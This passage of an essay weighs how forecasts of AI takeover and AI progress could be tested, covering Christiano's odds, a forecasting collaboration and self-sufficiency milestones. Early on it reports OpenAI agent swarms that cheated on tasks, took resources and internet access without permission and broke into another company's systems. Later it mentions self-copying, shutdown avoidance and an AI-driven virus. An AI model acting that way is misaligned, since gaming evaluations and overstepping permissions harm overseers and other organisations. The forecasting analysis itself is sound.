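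The events of 2026 fit both accounts. In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) describe swarms of AI agents at OpenAI that worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents also broke into another company's systems. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored. Barnett and colleagues had named cheating for reward as one of the more plausible future risks, since earlier models already did it. But Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect a system with goals of its own to acquire resources.

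Optimists could make their view testable by predicting that the next models will behave this way less often in the same tests once companies have fixed these faults. If the fixes keep failing as models become more capable, that should count against the comparison with cars and planes.

Sceptics about AGI claim that current systems only *derive* and never *originate*, meaning that they transform patterns from their training data but can't reach anything really new, however large they become. One version from 2026 is better than most because it specifies what would refute it. A system would have to do four things under controlled conditions: solve tasks whose solutions have no counterpart in its training data, revise its beliefs after new observations, correct its errors by checking them against outside facts, and give more varied answers as tasks become less familiar. Its author put the chance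 of something close to this happening within five years at about 10%.

The five predictions that accompany the claim are weaker. All five came with evidence that was already available, so they explained known results and carried no risk. One prediction, that people would keep loosening the definition of AGI, is about how people talk. Another was that AI would level off well short of real generalisation on unfamiliar tasks, based on a fall in scores from 85% on the first ARC-AGI test to about 1% on the second. Astra has since scored 95% on the second test.

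A defender could reply that the puzzles must have needed only recombination. This reply is easy to make because the definition counts an output as original only if recombining earlier material can't explain it. It's hard to name a human proof that would qualify, since every proof combines known steps. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a harder case for the defender, because mathematicians had looked for one for decades. If that doesn't count either, the claim is as empty as the one about "true" intelligence unless the defender names a discovery that would count.

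*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a more substantial rival to the predictions of doom. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt a tool even after it works. Rapid benchmark gains and slow adoption would fit this view, but for a while they would also fit the view that AI will soon improve itself inside a few companies and change the outside world later, so each side can read the same year's news as confirmation.

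Barnett has remarked that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until about 2029, though he rejects the kind of ending it describes. If he is right, the scenario's grades so far, however good, can't show whether his view or the scenario's is correct. The remark also slightly weakens his complaint about MIRI, because he evidently accepts that two views can make the same near-term predictions for years and still differ completely about the ending.

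Adoption data should distinguish Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions from those of rival theories sooner than benchmark scores do. One could measure how many years pass between AI matching professionals at a job in tests and half of employers using it for that job. One could also check whether employers let it work unsupervised where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor could publish the number of years that would be short enough to contradict their theory.

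### Christiano's "high risk"

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a new board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The claim has a deadline but gives no probability and doesn't define "takeover". "High risk" is vaguer than "likely" because it depends on what is at stake. People would call a 2% chance of a plane crash very high, but a 2% chance of rain at a picnic low.

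Christiano's next few sentences explained much of this. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as saying that a takeover means AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano found it hard to say how high the risk was, but called it "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true figure is lower because governments will step in.

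Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published the following week, got several more figures out of him.

| Event | Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Three years | None | "high risk" |
| Takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| Takeover | One year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
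| Takeover | One year | No precautions that slow developers much | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
| Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

Constantin (2026) reported the third estimate under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. "About 10%" is a natural reading of the board member's words, but 6% would also fit them.

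The figures are at least consistent with one another. A constant risk of about 21% a year adds up to 50% over three years. Christiano said that much of the risk lies further out, so the risk in the first year should be below 21%, which is compatible with "significantly more than 10%".

These forecasts will be slow to test. A rival might give takeover a 1% chance over the same three years. If companies go as fast as possible and there is no takeover by November 2029, the likelihood ratio will favour the rival by about 2 to 1. If there is a takeover, it will favour Christiano by 50 to 1. A single year without a takeover is much weaker evidence, favouring a rival who said 1% over someone who said 10% by only 1.1 to 1.

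The 50% forecast may never be scored, because it applies only if development is as fast as possible. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. If they do, the condition will not be met, and three years without the predicted event won't count against the forecast. Because a warning that people heed can look just like a false alarm, the condition needs to be defined in advance, including how long a pause, and at how many companies, would cancel the forecast.

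Unlike extinction, a takeover as he defines it might leave survivors who could say whether it happened. But his definition depends on what would happen if someone tried to stop the AIs, so a takeover could go unnoticed until somebody tried.

Other researchers have given odds too, but for different events. wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two of them. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, sees a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will end your normal life within a year, by killing or enslaving you or through side effects such as a major war. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic sees a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. These two numbers and Christiano's can't be ranked by pessimism, since a war that AI set off could fit Shlegeris's description without fitting either of the others. Shlegeris's version is the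 easiest to check, because readers will know in November 2027 whether they are still living normally.

### Sceptics and the concerned

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure, which anyone could check against the same records, with "P(doom)", the probability people give to AI wiping out humanity. There are no past AI takeovers to count, but people can agree in advance which earlier events would make a takeover seem more or less likely, and then count those events.

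To do this, they need *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Call the catastrophe *C* and the early indicator *I*. Then

P(*C*) = P(*I*) × P(*C* if *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(*C* if not *I*)

A person who states all these numbers before knowing the result has committed to how far, and in which direction, they will change their mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the most thorough attempt to find such indicators. (It was later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).) In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about the technology. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions, most of which would be resolved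 by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
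| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates hardly converged, and much of the change in them had nothing to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would be far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

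The definition of catastrophe makes the main forecast almost impossible to grade. Short of extinction, it required the world's population to stay below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The indicators were meant to be more practical. The institute illustrates a good one for each group:

| | Chance of indicator | Risk today | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
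|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 20% | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The first of these two indicators would be good news. The second would be bad news and would more than triple the sceptic's estimate of the risk, but that would close less than three points of the 24-point gap. This is partly why no question the participants found did much to reduce their disagreement.

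One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, while a "no" would reassure the concerned. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Other strong questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned wanted to know about progress in research on controlling AI, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI.

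Economic effects and most advances in ability were poor indicators because the participants were forecasting the rest of the century, and both groups already expected powerful AI within that time. Christiano gave hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI as a reason for his alarm, but he is forecasting the next three years, so it matters a great deal to him how soon powerful AI arrives.

The question about dangerous abilities isn't due to be resolved until 2030, and events since 2023 are relevant to it but don't settle it. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines, then runs on their chips while it works out how to infect more. OpenAI's agents acquired resources without permission. A judge would still have to decide whether abilities that appeared in separate systems, one of which people had built for the purpose, amount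 to what the question describes. Before then, the institute could ask the same 22 people for their probabilities again. If the sceptics meant what they said about demonstrations, their estimates should have risen.

### Indicators closer to the event

Ajeya Cotra suggests a milestone more directly connected to extinction. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could make copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, and make chips. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would soon stop working too. In early 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

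Nobody can run the full test, but people can test parts of it, for example by operating a chip factory or a power station for a month with no human on the site or at the controls. This would also help to decide between Cotra and Kaveh, who thinks that material bottlenecks rule out a machine civilisation within the decade. If robots were running whole chip factories by 2030, he would have to explain which bottleneck was left. But Cotra points out that AIs could take over while they still depended on people for physical work, so a government that waited for self-sufficiency before acting could be too late.

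People who warn of catastrophe can also say in advance when they would relax. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposes that they seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels "basically like it does today", meaning June 2025. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. But a stop-loss order needs a specific price, and Valentine admits that he can't define his condition precisely. Judged by METR's time horizons, the condition has already failed, because they have risen from about two hours in mid-2025 to as many as 27. But Valentine suspected that the danger would always seem to be just around the corner, and that could happen however long the time horizons become. Christiano could make his own condition precise by publishing the probability he would give to a takeover in the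 following three years if November 2029 came, nobody had slowed down, and humans were still in charge.
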